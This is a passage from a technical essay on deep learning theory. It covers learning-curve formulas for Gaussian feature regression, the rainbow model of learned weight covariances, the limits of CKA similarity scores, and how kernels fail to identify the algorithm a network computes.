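An explanation of learning should also tell us how well a network will do on new inputs. For regression with fixed features, the kernel and the target are often enough. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2023), in *Learning Curves for Deep Structured Gaussian Feature Models*, recover a known formula for regression without a penalty on Gaussian features. Let σᵢ be the variance of the features along direction i, and let n be the number of noise-free examples, with n smaller than the number of directions. We first find the number κ for which

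Σᵢ σᵢ/(σᵢ + κ) = n.

On average, the fitted function then misses a share κ/(σᵢ + κ) of the target's component along direction i. To get the test error, we square these shares, weight them by the target's variance in each direction, add them up, and multiply by 1/(1 − Σᵢ(σᵢ/(σᵢ + κ))²/n). This factor accounts for the random choice of examples.

For instance, suppose 1,000 directions each have variance 10, another 10,000 each have variance 0.1, and we have 2,000 examples, which makes κ about 0.83. If the target lies along a strong direction, the test error is about 1% of the target's variance. If it lies along a weak one, the error is about 154%, which is worse than always predicting zero. The kernel is the same in both cases, so to predict the error we also need to know how the target lines up with the kernel, which a similarity score between two networks doesn't measure.

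Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan extend the formula to deep linear networks with random hidden weights, whose covariances can favour some directions. They use the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous. Such structure in the first layer can improve generalisation, because it has the same effect as changing the covariance of the data. But in later layers it never helps without a penalty.

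In very wide networks, finite width causes each hidden layer to add an error proportional to the number of examples divided by the participation ratio of the layer's weight covariance. With 100 examples and 10,000 equally strong directions, the quotient is 0.01. If only 1,000 of the directions carry any variance, it is 0.1, as if the layer were ten times narrower.

This result is compatible with the rainbow model, even though later layers in that model learn useful low-rank covariances. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan draw the layers independently, whereas a rainbow network rotates each covariance to align it with the layer below. The covariances alone therefore don't fully describe what a deep network has learned, because their benefit depends on the rotations between layers.

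In the same model, changing the power-law decay rate of the weight eigenvalues did not change the scaling laws for the test error. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) adds that structured weights can limit the performance of random-feature models and change how fast finite-width corrections shrink.

Schröder and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network to tell even digits from odd ones, then refitted only its readout on different numbers of examples. When they estimated the feature covariances from data, their formula matched the test errors well at several stages of training. Their simpler recursion, which computes the covariances from the weights, worked for trained networks only in the lazy regime. So measured covariances can predict how well a readout will generalise, even when we can't yet derive them from the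 weights.

*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) studies inputs that form two clusters, and compares the actual error with the prediction for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. The prediction fails when the target is correlated with the cluster structure, and the correction grows with the square of that correlation. Classification labels often follow clusters in the data, so a formula based only on covariances may fail on the classification tasks that interest us.

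### What the rainbow model adds to a similarity score

A similarity score compares existing networks, whereas the rainbow model has testable consequences. If the model is right, networks with freshly drawn neurons should work, weight covariances from different seeds should match after rotation, and errors should fall as width increases. All three predictions held at least roughly for scattering networks on CIFAR-10.

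The resampling test is the most informative of these. Two networks could have a CKA of 1 because training produces the same 512 highly specialised neurons from every seed. Replacing those neurons with Gaussian draws would then probably ruin the network. Networks can also fail this test in practice, since Guth and colleagues found Gaussian resampling inadequate for ImageNet. The prediction about width is less distinctive because it follows from any theory in which kernels converge.

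The rainbow theorem's bound on the squared difference in outputs is proportional to the function's squared RKHS norm, which CKA leaves out. For the first network in the first pair of kernels above, the squared norm is 0.01 for the label u and 1 for v, so the bound is 100 times looser for v. One could test whether the actual differences follow this pattern by fitting readouts for many labels to the hidden layers of networks with different seeds. If they do, the networks should disagree more on labels that require a larger norm.

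### Does the kernel only restate the result?

The main objection is that the kernel comes from networks that have already learned the task. In the extreme case, the kernel is f(x)f(x′), which contains the learned function itself. Trained classifiers can come close to this. Simon and colleagues describe neural collapse, a regularity that Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020. Late in training, the last-layer activations for each class gather tightly around their average, and the class averages end up equally far apart. With ten equally common classes, the centred kernel on the training images is then, up to scale, 1 for two images in the same class and −1/9 for two in different classes.

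We could write down that table from the labels alone, and every fully collapsed network would have it, including one that had memorised random labels. When networks have fully collapsed, agreement between seeds on the training images shows only that both networks fitted the labels. Comparisons on new images, or at earlier layers, are more informative.

The resampling experiment gives Guth and colleagues a reasonable reply. A summary that only restated one network's outputs would not let us build another network with different neurons. The summary is also fairly compact, since a layer with 512 neurons and 512 inputs has about 262,000 weights, while a covariance of rank 30 takes about 15,000 numbers. But besides the covariances, the procedure uses the trained network's readout, and its activations as a reference for the rotations.

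The rainbow model is therefore a partial explanation. It accounts for the agreement between seeds, but not for why a layer amplifies one set of 30 directions rather than another. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that a complete model would include the training dynamics.

Simon, Guth and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to start from the training process. They accept assumptions about trained weights for now, but think the theory should eventually explain them. They also point out that physicists found many laws, including Boyle's law for gases, as empirical regularities before anyone could derive them. The learned covariances may likewise be an empirical regularity that has yet to be derived.

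The objection no longer holds when we can calculate the kernel without a trained network. Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations do this, but only for small problems. Guth and colleagues suggest an approximation that needs less computation and uses no labels in the hidden layers. It replaces the first layer's weight covariance with the covariance of the images, computes the resulting features, uses their covariance for the second layer, and so on. Directions found without labels work well in early layers but less well in deeper ones, so the part of the kernel that we still have to measure from a trained network is mostly the part that depends on the labels.

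### What a kernel leaves out

Even a kernel derived from first principles would not identify the algorithm a network runs. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are each +1 or −1, and a network has to compute their product. One network computes |a + b| − 1, and another computes 1 − |a − b|. Both give the right answer for all four combinations, so a layer containing this feature has the same kernel in both networks. But if we set both inputs to 0, the first network gives −1 and the second +1.

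Measuring the kernel on more inputs would reveal that difference, but it would not always show how a network computes a function. For example, a network can compute |z| as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) or as 2ReLU(z) − z. These are equal for every z, so we would have to look at the layer below to tell them apart.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes a related point about neuroscience, where researchers use the same scores to compare artificial networks with brains. CKA and Procrustes compare what a linear readout can extract, and their inventors never intended them to show that two systems share a mechanism. The paper cites experiments by Avitan and Golan (2025) in which researchers knew which model had generated the data, but a different model frequently scored best under a linear readout.

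How much this omission matters depends on the question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the features, circuits and algorithms inside trained networks. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of aggregate statistics to complement that work, since the theory could not answer questions about meaning on its own. Leaving out individual neurons may matter little in some networks. In a Gaussian rainbow network, each neuron's weights are drawn at random, so Guth and colleagues suggest treating the principal directions of the weight covariance as the learned features instead. In networks with specialised neurons, such as those trained on ImageNet, a kernel would hide structure that matters to someone studying the network's algorithm.
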